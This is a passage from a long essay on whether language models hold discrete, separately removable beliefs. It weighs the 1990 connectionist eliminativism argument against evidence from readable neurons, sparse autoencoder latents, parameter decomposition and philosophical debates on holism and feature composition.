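gives the tokens that a neuron's pattern typically makes more or less likely. For the neuron described earlier, "John" would be near the top or, since that neuron's important activations are negative, near the bottom.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To test these readings, they switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The result is stronger than Cammarata's estimate in one respect, because it concerns the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. But a lens that gives its readings in tokens is better at detecting concepts that have a word, so it could miss a second contribution that has no obvious word.

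Individual neurons also seem useful for steering models and detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add when they do. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, whereas SAE latents did much worse than trained methods in AxBench. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

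Superposition may still occur in the rest of the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all of which write into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the patterns they write can't all be at right angles. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues for superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, readable neurons don't make the Golden Gate Bridge latent and others like it redundant, since those latents come from the residual stream.

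### Facts that are distributed and still readable

Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts matters most for the 1990 argument. They report that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until an experimenter has changed many of its neurons, yet these neurons tend to represent concepts related to that fact. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as "distributed" but "still readable", and they trace the recall of a fact through several interpretable paths.

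Suppose, as an invented example, that ten neurons representing things like apostles, Gospels and the name John each add 0.2 in favour of "John" over "Luke" as the author of the fourth Gospel, and that the rest of the network adds 1.1 in favour of "Luke". "John" wins by 0.9. Switching off any four of the neurons leaves "John" ahead by 0.1, and switching off a fifth changes the answer to "Luke". Each neuron has a clear meaning and a definite effect, but no single neuron is necessary for the answer, and none represents the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel.

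In Network A, the information that dogs have fur was also spread over many parts, but those parts had no meaning that anyone could identify. Ramsey and colleagues suggested that distributed storage and neurons without symbolic meaning typically go together. On this evidence, storage in Llama is distributed even though most of the neurons involved can be interpreted. It also makes sense to ask whether the neuron for John contributed to a particular answer, and an experimenter can find out by switching it off.

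The model may not store each fact separately, because the neuron that adds "John" for the Gospel also adds it for the password cracker. Removing that neuron would weaken both answers. In a word processor, by contrast, each sentence would have its own copy of "John". The ten neurons might still form a combination specific to one fact, even though each neuron is shared. Showing this would require removing the combination's joint effect and finding that the model's other answers about John, apostles and Gospels were unchanged.

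So, strictly speaking, the 1990 argument may not apply to a model like Llama. But an eliminativist could drop the condition on neurons without weakening the argument much. The inference from distributed storage to the absence of beliefs relies on the claim that no proposition has its own separate part of the network, and a neuron that stands for "John" does not stand for a proposition.

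## Evidence from the weights, where lasting knowledge is stored

A person who believes that kangaroos are marsupials still believes it while asleep. A latent for kangaroos, however, is active only while the model processes text about kangaroos, so whatever the model retains between such texts must be in its weights.

### Activation patterns and dispositions

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues considered a suggestion from several people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, to look for the hidden code in activations. When Network A receives the code for "dogs have fur", its four hidden neurons take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably in hundredths). Each proposition produces its own point in a four-dimensional space, so perhaps the point for "dogs have fur" is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues disagreed, because people have an enormous number of beliefs at once and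 keep them for years, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time, and only while it has an input.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief could be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when it receives a certain input. Such a disposition lasts even when the input is absent, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues objected that these dispositions cannot act separately. They could make no sense of the claim that a network's disposition to react to one proposition played a part in its reaction to another, or of the claim that it did not. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel, or he may have reached his conclusion some time ago and now be reporting it. Network A's dispositions do not distinguish these cases.

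The objection to activation patterns holds for any ordinary network, because no activation pattern lasts. The objection to dispositions is weaker, because some dispositions are separable. A car's dispositions to brake and to steer depend on different parts, so a mechanic can remove one and leave the other. Ramsey and colleagues' claim that the dispositions of Network A are "functionally inseparable" is about that network's weights, and it could be false of another network.

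### The debate of the 1990s

The philosopher Andy Clark returned to activation patterns in 1990, using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups a network's hidden patterns by similarity and then groups the groups. For NETtalk, this gave a tree with vowels on one main branch and consonants on the other. Versions of NETtalk trained from different random starting weights ended up with very different weights but nearly the same tree. Clark argued that a list of weights is therefore not the only scientific description of a network, and that networks with different weights can belong to the same kind at a higher level.

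Paul Smolensky argued in 1995 that predicates such as "believes that dogs have fur" can be projectable for networks. A network with no hidden neurons shows how this could be so. Suppose it accepts a proposition with input code $\mathbf{x}_p$ whenever

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_p > c$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of its weights and $c$ is a threshold. Two networks that accept the proposition may not have a single weight in common, but both lists of weights lie on the same side of a flat boundary. Suppose also that a training step on $p$ adds a small multiple $\eta\,\mathbf{x}_p$ to the weights. The network's support for any other proposition $q$ then changes by $\eta\,\mathbf{x}_p\cdot\mathbf{x}_q$, whatever its weights were before. So there is a law about what happens when such a network learns $p$, and it applies to networks that would look chaotically different on paper.

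In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that if the weights that encode one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation encoded in the same weights. They offered a very simple network, which Egan also cites, as a counterexample.

Stich and Ted Warfield replied to Clark and Smolensky in 1995 and defended the original argument. The 1990 objections still have some force against both Clark and Smolensky. Clark's clusters are groups of temporary patterns. The condition on the weights in the example above lasts, and different networks can share it. But it is a condition on all the weights together, and no part of it could operate on one occasion but not another.

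Appealing to SAE latents largely repeats Clark's appeal to clusters, with better tools. One activation can contain hundreds of latents, and experimenters can remove them one at a time, so it is no longer a good objection that a network has only one pattern at once. But latents last no longer than clusters do. If defenders of latents reply that the model is always disposed to activate its kangaroo latent, they have adopted Block and Jackson's proposal and need to show that this disposition is separate from the others.

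One can try to make the removal of a latent permanent. If $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and $\mathbf{d}$ is the latent's direction, with length one, then

$$W' = W - \mathbf{d}\,(\mathbf{d}^{\top}W)$$

is a new matrix that never writes anything along $\mathbf{d}$. Replacing every such matrix in this way removes the direction from the model for good. It also removes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with $\mathbf{d}$. And if $\mathbf{d}$ stands for dogs, the model loses its way of representing dogs in general, which is much more than forgetting that they have fur.

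### Fixed links between latents

The links between transcoder latents are better candidates for lasting beliefs than the latents themselves, because each link is a dot product that does not change with the input. If a latent for dogs had a strong positive link to a latent for fur, the link would still exist while the model processed a text about trains, but it would have an effect only when the dog latent was active.

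Ramsey and colleagues allowed that in networks where single units stand for features, a strong positive connection from one unit to another might count as representing the proposition that if the first feature is present, so is the second. They excluded such networks from their argument. If a transcoder correctly described a language model as a network of this sort, their argument would not apply to the model either.

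One obstacle to reading knowledge from the weights is that most links between latents are probably meaningless. Two dictionaries of a million latents each have a trillion possible links between them. In a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, more than a million of these links would exceed 0.1 in size by chance, since even random directions overlap slightly. Many of these chance links would be harmless because the two concepts never occur together, but someone reading the weights could not tell them from knowledge by their strength. Turner and colleagues consider weights the natural basis for describing a network in a way that holds in every context, and say superposition is why we cannot simply read them.

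The other obstacle, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues raise in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), is that the links belong to the transcoder. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it imitates, often with many more units, so it could reproduce the layer's outputs by a computation the layer could not perform. It also gives little guidance on editing, because someone who found the link from dogs to fur would still not know which of the model's own weights to change.

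### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights, but it is not obvious where to divide them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. The later evidence on readable neurons weakens this claim for neurons, though it also showed that a single fact can depend on many of them.

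In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers and propose writing it as a sum of lists of the same length, which they call parameter components. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism spread over many neurons and layers, they contend that one component would contain the whole mechanism. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

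This is very close to what Ramsey and colleagues said was missing. The component would be a lasting part of the weights, active only on some occasions, and removable without disturbing the rest.

The first version of the method trains the components to meet three conditions. They must sum to the original weights. On any input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each must also be simple, involving as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible. To choose the components for an input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the $k$ with the largest estimated effects, and trains them to reproduce the whole network's output.

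This was expensive, because every component is as large as the network. The result also depended heavily on $k$, which nobody knows in advance, and gradients are often poor estimates of a part's effect. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the choice of $k$ with random partial removal:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, $W \approx \mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top} + \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^{\top} + \dots$. Each of these subcomponents measures how much of the pattern $\mathbf{v}$ is in the incoming activation and adds that much of the pattern $\mathbf{u}$ to the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
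2. For a given input, have small helper networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An indispensable subcomponent stays whole, while a removable one may keep any fraction of its strength.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original.
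5. Adjust the subcomponents and the helper networks so that the outputs match, the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and the importances are as low as possible. Then repeat with new inputs.

Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into full components.

The random fractions help detect important components whose effects cancel out. Suppose one component adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only ever removed all the supposedly unimportant components together could call both unimportant. Removing either alone does change the output, and random fractions reveal this. They also rule out inventing a separate component for every training example and declaring it the only important one on that example. Such a lookup table would reproduce every output without describing the network, but the outputs go wrong once the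 other components are partly switched on.

### Networks whose parts were known

Both teams tested their methods on the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two hidden dimensions. Each feature has its own column of two weights, so a correct method should find five components, one per column. The first method found the right directions but made the components about 10% too small. The stochastic method recovered both direction and size almost perfectly, and did the same for 40 features in ten hidden dimensions. Singular value decomposition, an older technique, could find at most two components in the smaller network.

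This is an encouraging check on the method but weak evidence against the 1990 argument. The five features overlap in the activations, but each has its own weights, while Network A was meant to show what happens when facts share weights.

A second network is a better test. It must compute a simple non-linear function, $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, of each of its 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so it uses several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. The inputs enter along random directions, so almost every weight into the neurons is involved in many functions. The stochastic method still split the matrix of incoming weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. Braun and colleagues had also found one component per function with the first method. When they removed a random half of the components, the output hardly changed if the component for the current input was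 kept, but the error was large if it was removed. Some components also helped compute a second function.

So a trained network can store many items in shared weights and still keep them separable. This is a direct counterexample to the inference from "every weight helps to encode many things" to "no part encodes any one thing". Unlike Forster and Saidel's example, it was found by an automatic search. However, the items are arithmetical functions, which nobody would call beliefs.

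The outgoing weights of the same network gave a different result. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents there, but nearly all of them mattered on every input, so they formed one undivided block. Any other 50 that added up to the same matrix would have worked as well. The first method had divided this matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think that division was a mistake caused by a bad choice of $k$, and they admit they did not know beforehand which answer was right. A network can therefore be modular in one matrix and holistic in another, and a wrong setting can lead a method to divide a matrix that has no separate parts.

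The methods also identified mechanisms spread across layers. When the 50 neurons were split between two layers, individual components found by the first method covered the neurons for one function in both layers. The stochastic method also worked with three layers, where the first method had struggled.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

The 2026 version replaces some of the random fractions with fractions chosen by an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the combination most damaging to the output. It also penalises subcomponents that are needed too often, which encourages training to separate unrelated mechanisms. The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, small even by the standards of 2019. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back, and split the other 24 into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000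 were in use. On average, 205 were needed at each token.

The number of parts in use stayed about the same when the number available was halved, doubled or quadrupled, whereas transcoders used more latents when they had more. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes this to the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. If one mechanism were split into several narrow versions and only one counted as important at a time, the others would interfere whenever they were partly switched on. This is some of the best evidence so far that a method can find a definite number of units. It does not show that the units themselves are definite, because the toy network also had a fixed number of parts, 50, even though they were interchangeable.

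How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what one does with those that are supposed to be unimportant:

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones whole, random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

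The adversary did far more damage. A standard measure of the gap between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of its search and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of "unimportant" parts therefore wrecks the output. The researchers want better robustness but have no settled view of how much is enough. It does not necessarily have to be perfect, because an adversary can also exploit random interference between parts that have no real function on the input. The lack of robustness is still a serious gap for the test of separate storage, since a belief that could be removed without other damage on its own, but not together with certain irrelevant ones, would be only partly discrete.

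Some subcomponents affect the output in only some of the contexts where they are active. One in the second layer, which helps determine which earlier words attention draws on, responds strongly to "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs. The output depends on it in "there is" or "it is". In "she is", it usually responds just as strongly but can be removed without effect, because its influence depends on a partner that responds to words such as "there" and "it". The subcomponent is always present in the weights, and it contributes to a grammatical distinction rather than a belief.

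The closest thing to a stored fact comes from the prompt "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" at a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two promote a pronoun after that verb. This is not enough to show that the model's knowledge about princesses has been found, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversary chose what to do with the other subcomponents. A set of 150 subcomponents held up much better, at 0.443.

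The model also has no separate record that princesses are female. One of the six subcomponents is also needed for various female names, for words associated with women, and in a range of scientific contexts, so removing it would affect much more than princesses. Male pronouns seem to be the default in this model, since with only the six subcomponents that suffice for "The prince lost his", it also continued the princess sentence with "his".

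The parts are made of the model's own weights, so researchers can edit them directly. They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed what it writes so that the model completed emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. Other text changed little. Training small changes to the weights on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only ten examples, the trained changes did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse across the whole dataset. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, but it does show that some lasting behaviours of a trained language model are separate enough to alter by hand.

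Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, illustrates the aim in its *Paper Summary* with the fact "Paris is the capital of France", which should be removable from the weights on prompts that do not need it. The published case studies cover pronouns, brackets, attention to earlier words and emoticons, but no fact of this kind. In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but a model with 67 million parameters is unlikely to store many facts.

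The count could also miss rare facts. The researchers counted a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeded one in a million. A subcomponent needed only for text that depends on whether kangaroos are marsupials could easily fall below that threshold. The method also allows a remainder, the difference between the true weights and the sum of the subcomponents, which it does not divide further. This remainder could hold some rarely needed knowledge.

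### A component for "dogs have fur"

In a large model, such a component would probably be a group of reading and writing patterns in several layers. It would be in the weights whatever the model was processing. For example, if answers about dogs' coats depended on a component, removing it during a conversation about trains, along with any other idle components, would have no effect. Engineers can already change a model's answer about a single fact by altering its weights, but this is weaker evidence for such components. The alteration may add an exception on top of shared machinery, in which case the original fact was not stored separately.

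Causal importance would also be an imperfect guide to what Clouseau relied on, because it measures what is needed for the output, which is not always what produced it. Suppose he used both grounds, either would have been enough, and each had its own component. Marking the hotel as important and the train as unimportant would meet all the training requirements, since he would reach the same conclusion whatever happened to the train component. The reverse would also meet them. Marking both as important incurs a larger penalty, so training favours marking only one, and the choice between them may be arbitrary.

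Applied to Network A, the method would probably find no component for "dogs have fur", and a short calculation shows why. Writing $\mathbf{x}$ for a proposition's code, which is an animal's code followed by a trait's, we have

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{dogs, fur}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{cats, fur}} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{dogs, paws}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{cats, paws}}$$

because the cats and the paws cancel out. A reading pattern $\mathbf{v}$ that gives zero for the three propositions on the right must therefore give zero for "dogs have fur" as well. No subcomponent of the incoming weights can respond to that proposition and to none of the others. Similarly, any change to these weights that leaves the hidden neurons' inputs the same for the other three propositions leaves them the same for "dogs have fur".

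This does not prove that no part matters for "dogs have fur" alone, because the neurons' non-linear step could in principle hide a subcomponent's effect on the other three. But if Network A learned something like the rule described at the start, its natural parts would concern the type of animal and the number of ones in the trait's code, and answering nearly every question would require all of them. The decomposition would then return one undivided block, like the outgoing weights of the 50-neuron network.

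In that case, Ramsey and colleagues would be right about Network A, but because of how they coded the propositions rather than because of distributed storage itself. The 50-neuron network also shared its weights, and its functions could still be separated, at least on the incoming side.

"Cats have legs", which Network A accepts although it never saw it in training, makes the same point from the other direction. The codes satisfy

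$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{cats, legs}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{dogs, legs}} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{cats, fur}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{dogs, fur}}$$

and all three propositions on the right were in the training set. What each hidden neuron receives for "cats have legs" is therefore completely fixed by what it receives for those three. Training never stored a record of the new proposition, and the network answers it in the same way as it answers "dogs have legs", which it was taught. If giving the right answer is enough for belief, it believes both. If a belief needs a stored item of its own, it believes neither.

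People seem to differ from Network A here. Someone may remember being told that dogs have legs but infer that cats do, and we ordinarily consider remembering and inferring different even when both answers come equally quickly. Removing components could reveal such a difference in a larger model. If the model infers that cats have legs from a general belief about mammals, removing the component for that belief should remove the answer about cats, unless the model also stores a separate record about cats.

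## Whether parts of an activation are parts of a thought

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs an activation by adding up latents for royalty, men and leadership. The latents are vectors that can be added, but the things they represent may not combine in the same way, so the sum doesn't show that the network is representing a king, or that this content consists of the contents royal, male and leader. If they don't combine that way, even stable and causally active latents would not reveal what an activation represents. This matters for whether networks have beliefs, because Ramsey and colleagues require a belief to have content, among other things.

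In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that the conclusion does not follow and that current latents are poor candidates for parts of meaning. The paper assumes only that the design of language models embodies a picture of meaning worth studying, not that this picture is correct.

### Meaning as position among other meanings

According to holism, a word means what it does because of its relations to many other words. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models embody this view. Their simplest example counts how often a word occurs near three others:

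| Nearby word | Count for "dog" | Count for "cat" | Count for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

If each column of counts is treated as a direction, the cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The table places "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "bird", even though it contains no description of a cat. Word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learns to predict missing words, typically gives each word about 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings end up close together, although nobody can interpret the numbers one by one. Transformers also adjust each word's numbers to the surrounding text, but Grindrod and colleagues think the holistic picture still holds.

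The standard objection to holism is that it makes meaning unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, then learning one new word changes the meaning of every word, and no two speakers mean exactly the same thing by any word. A holist can reply that the speakers' meanings are similar enough, but Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that holists have no principled measure of similarity, because two words can be close in one space and far apart in another.

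Grindrod and colleagues answer that only relative distances matter. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(Q\mathbf{x})\cdot(Q\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

so rotating the whole space moves every word without changing any of the relations between them. They also built two small models from growing amounts of text. Words that the language uses often and consistently kept their relations best.

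This is another reason to doubt that networks with different weights have nothing in common, since the same words could still be close to each other in each network. The networks would then share an arrangement of word meanings, but not a belief.

### Meaning as a sum of features

Latents suggest a different view, which Grindrod calls feature composition. On this view, "king" means what it does because its representation combines features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the network might remove *ferocious* and *large* from "lion" and add *cuddly*. Jerrold Katz and Fodor proposed a similar theory in 1963. Word2vec gave the idea some support, because subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". SAEs seem to extend this from a few directions to millions.

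Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that an SAE's ability to rebuild an activation from latents does not guarantee that the latents are its meaningful parts. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and the same column would help to rebuild many different words. Those words would share something about their font and spacing that has nothing to do with their meaning.

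The analogy shows that rebuilding is not enough. It doesn't show that holism is the better description, because the two pictures fit the same geometry. Suppose two activations are sums of the same features, with strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and that the feature directions are at right angles. Then

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} = s_1t_1 + s_2t_2 + \dots$$

so "king" and "queen" are close because both contain a lot of *royal*. In the other direction, someone who knew only the distances between activations could still train an SAE. The distances fix the activations up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. An SAE can absorb all three by turning its dictionary and changing its constants, and the same latents would then respond to the same texts. An SAE therefore uses nothing about the activations beyond their distances from one another. To decide whether the features or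 the distances are more basic, one has to look at what the later layers respond to.

### The latents on "growing"

Grindrod also looks at actual latents. Near the start of *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael describes "growing grim" about the mouth. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made for their one-layer model, four latents are noticeably active on "growing":

| What the latent responds to | Activity, as a share of its maximum |
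|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45% |
| Words that make "me", "myself" or "I" likely to follow | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs to do with the body | 8% |

This example is a favourable one for the feature composition view, because most words activate more latents, some of them hard to relate to the word's meaning. Even here, Grindrod finds that the "grow" latent accounts for most of the word's meaning and the others add little.

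The labels also fit the meaning badly. Ishmael uses "growing" to mean "becoming", but according to its automatic label, the main latent responds more to literal increases in size or quantity. The latent for "me" and "myself" seems to reflect the model's prediction of what comes next. That prediction isn't part of the meaning of "growing", but its presence is unsurprising because the activation has to support predicting the next word. However, a one-layer model may be a poor choice for studying composed meanings because it has little capacity to compose them.

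For a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, Grindrod randomly sampled 25 latents from five layers. Their labels include salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries and video compression standards, which look much too specific to be parts of other meanings. The largest dictionaries have far more latents than the language has words, so their training does not favour a small set of basic meanings. A sample from a Matryoshka dictionary, whose nested design is supposed to encourage general latents, was not much better. The most general group included forms of "to be" but also error handling in just-in-time compilation, while the most specific group included the word "the".

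This is fairly good evidence against treating latents as parts of word meanings, but weaker evidence against treating them as parts of thoughts. An activation in the middle layers of a network can carry information about a whole passage, and "sports injuries" would be a reasonable part of what a model represents about a story on a footballer's knee.

### Better than strips of paper

The best reply to the paper analogy is that some latents change the model's behaviour in the way their labels predict. Random strips of paper have no such predictable effect. Moving the third column of "king" to the sheet for "lamp" produces a mess. But if a cut happened to separate "un" from "kind", moving that strip in front of "tidy" would produce a word with a predictable meaning. So a part of a written word can also be a part of its meaning, and the evidence is that it makes the same contribution in different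 surroundings.

Some latents pass a test like this. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for Texas with those for California, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin. Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests a causal role, but points out that steering usually pushes latents well beyond their normal levels and often makes the model produce nonsense.

The reply applies better to some latents than to others. A latent that directly makes the word "Austin" more likely also changes behaviour as predicted, but it could do so without representing anything about Texas. The California swap is more convincing because the network still had to compute the new state's capital in a later step. Dictionaries for networks with random weights also contain readable latents, and these may be no better than strips of paper. The typical SAE latent steered poorly in AxBench, so we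 can't assume that a latent works like "un" just because a few others do. Even if every latent in a set worked this way, that would not explain how they combine into a claim, since a sum does not record which item plays which role.

### Half of "royal"

Fodor later gave up the theory he had proposed with Katz, partly because hardly any words besides "bachelor" and "vixen" seem to have definitions, and partly because children do not seem to learn basic meanings first and then combine them. Grindrod thinks a defender of features can answer both objections. Definitions may have failed because they treated each ingredient of a meaning as either present or absent, whereas a feature can contribute to any degree. Features learned from huge amounts of text are also a new kind of evidence, which may outweigh the lack of support from child psychology.

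The residuum problem, as Fodor called it, is harder. If the meaning of "red" consists of *colour* and something else, that other part should be a possible meaning by itself. But it is hard to see how it could apply to anything that is not a colour, and if it is enough to identify red, then *colour* is redundant. The problem does not affect every word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts red with triangles, which are polygons with three sides. "Three-sided" makes sense without "polygon", but the only thing that distinguishes red from other colours is being red.

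A network can have such a leftover even when a definition cannot. For example, Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the direction of a latent for "short". The remainder would have to represent the word "short" without the fact that it begins with S, which is not a possible meaning. It was still a possible pattern of activity, though it no longer mattered much to the model's answer about the first letter. So the S part was not redundant in the network, even though every "short" starts with S. Similarly, a layer that only needed to distinguish coloured things from uncoloured ones could read one *colour* direction for red, blue and green.

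This answers Fodor's objection for activations, but it also counts against inferring that the parts of an activation are parts of its content, because an activation pattern can be divided into parts even when its meaning can't be.

Grindrod adds that the problem gets worse when features come in degrees, because it is unclear what "king" would represent if *royal* were active at half its normal strength. Suppose that *royal* at full strength raises the output score of "throne" by 2 relative to "chair". Models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so this multiplies the odds of "throne" over "chair" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. At half strength, it multiplies them by $e$, or about 2.7. The model then favours the same royal words less strongly, rather than writing about people who are partly royal. If a later neuron responded to *royal* only above 60% of its full strength, *royal*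 at half strength would have no effect on that neuron.

In this example, the strength belongs to the way the network carries the content, as loudness belongs to a voice. In real latents, the role of strength varies. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied indicated the script far more reliably when it was strongly active, so its strength behaves like confidence. For the latents that track the number of characters in a line, the relative strengths give the position, so halving one would change what is represented. The question about half strength therefore has an answer for each latent, and experimenters can look for it. But a defender of composition can no longer assume that latents combine like words in a phrase, where each word is either present or absent. Grindrod leaves the residuum problem open.

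### Whether features have to be countable

Grindrod concludes that holism can accommodate features by treating them as more items of the same kind as words. Latents with related meanings tend to lie close together, as words do, so one could add them to the same network of similarities.

Grindrod's remaining difficulty is that features are directions, and between any two directions there is a third. This would give infinitely many features, which would be hard to arrange in a network of separate nodes. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. Meaning seems to be at least partly discrete, even if the space is continuous. Holism is then tenable as long as the features are countable.

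Countability does not seem to be quite the right condition. The fractions are countable, but there is always another one between any two, so countable things need not be separate. If holism needs only distances, it is compatible with a continuum, since any two points on a map are a definite distance apart even though the points are uncountable. Separateness matters much more to the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, which is about whether a network has discrete parts at all.

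Intuitions about salt are also weak evidence about a network. If the two features add, an activation would contain the halfway direction when a text mentioned both equally, so that direction could have content without being a third feature. Experiments on in-between points are better evidence, but their results differ. Pushing a model's activations from one weekday towards the next produced an abrupt change, whereas representations of character counts lie on a smooth curve.

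### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a more general worry about treating features as the parts of a model's thinking. Smith separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong version is that all, or nearly all, of them are. The weak version is enough to explain why Garg and colleagues call the hypothesis "remarkably useful".

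Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false. Much research also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this assumption and the strong version were both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Smith is not sure how many researchers would defend that claim, but thinks some AI safety plans depend on it, such as listing every feature and checking whether it is dangerous.

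One doubt is about which concepts count as simple. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of all the breeds, in which case "greyhound" might be simpler. A wide enough dictionary could have a latent for every example in its training data, which would be precise but useless. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

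The best reply is that units do not have to be simple. Peng and colleagues identify atoms by how they combine across texts, whatever people think of them, and a hidden code could contain compounds. The drawback is that folk psychology explains people in terms of ordinary concepts, which these units might not match.

A latent may also have no meaning apart from its use. Smith's example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a label based on input text would miss a latent like this. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but many of them seemed to do something more specific on the texts that activated them most strongly.

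Researchers can respond by including a latent's effects in its label. That is how Goel and colleagues distinguished two latents for green that were active on nearly the same texts. But if a latent's meaning depends on what later layers do with it, a change elsewhere in the network can change its meaning. This is a kind of holism. It conflicts with Fodor's later view, atomism, on which having one concept never requires having any other, as Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, explain. (Grindrod thinks that SAEs suggest atomism, because a dictionary is a flat list whose entries get their labels one at a time.)

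Holism about meaning does not rule out discrete parts, however. A bishop's possible moves in chess depend on the rules and the other pieces, but a player can lose one bishop and keep every other piece. Ramsey and colleagues similarly accepted that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without many other beliefs about keys and refrigerators. So latents could be separately removable even if their meanings depend on one another.

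In a later review of the essay, Smith is more confident and says that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". The main reason is a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it, then something must also understand the latent, and so on. This is a good objection to the idea that activating a latent is all there is to understanding. Latents can still be working parts of the model, because the next layer can respond to a latent without understanding it. Smith would probably agree, since he also holds in the review that representations get their meaning from their functions.

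### Rules that nothing in the system states

Smith's last argument is that a system can know something without having any part that represents it. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Dennett's three kinds of representation:

- An explicit representation is a stored item that the system can interpret and use.
- An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
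- A tacit representation is built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator answers "4" to 2 + 2 because of its wiring, without consulting any rule of arithmetic.

A chess player might likewise move knights correctly without storing a rule about them. Smith adds that the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a very deep search through possible games, and that the reasons for the move may not be stored anywhere. So even when Claude 3 Sonnet can name a London borough for which the dictionary has no latent, a larger dictionary might not find one.

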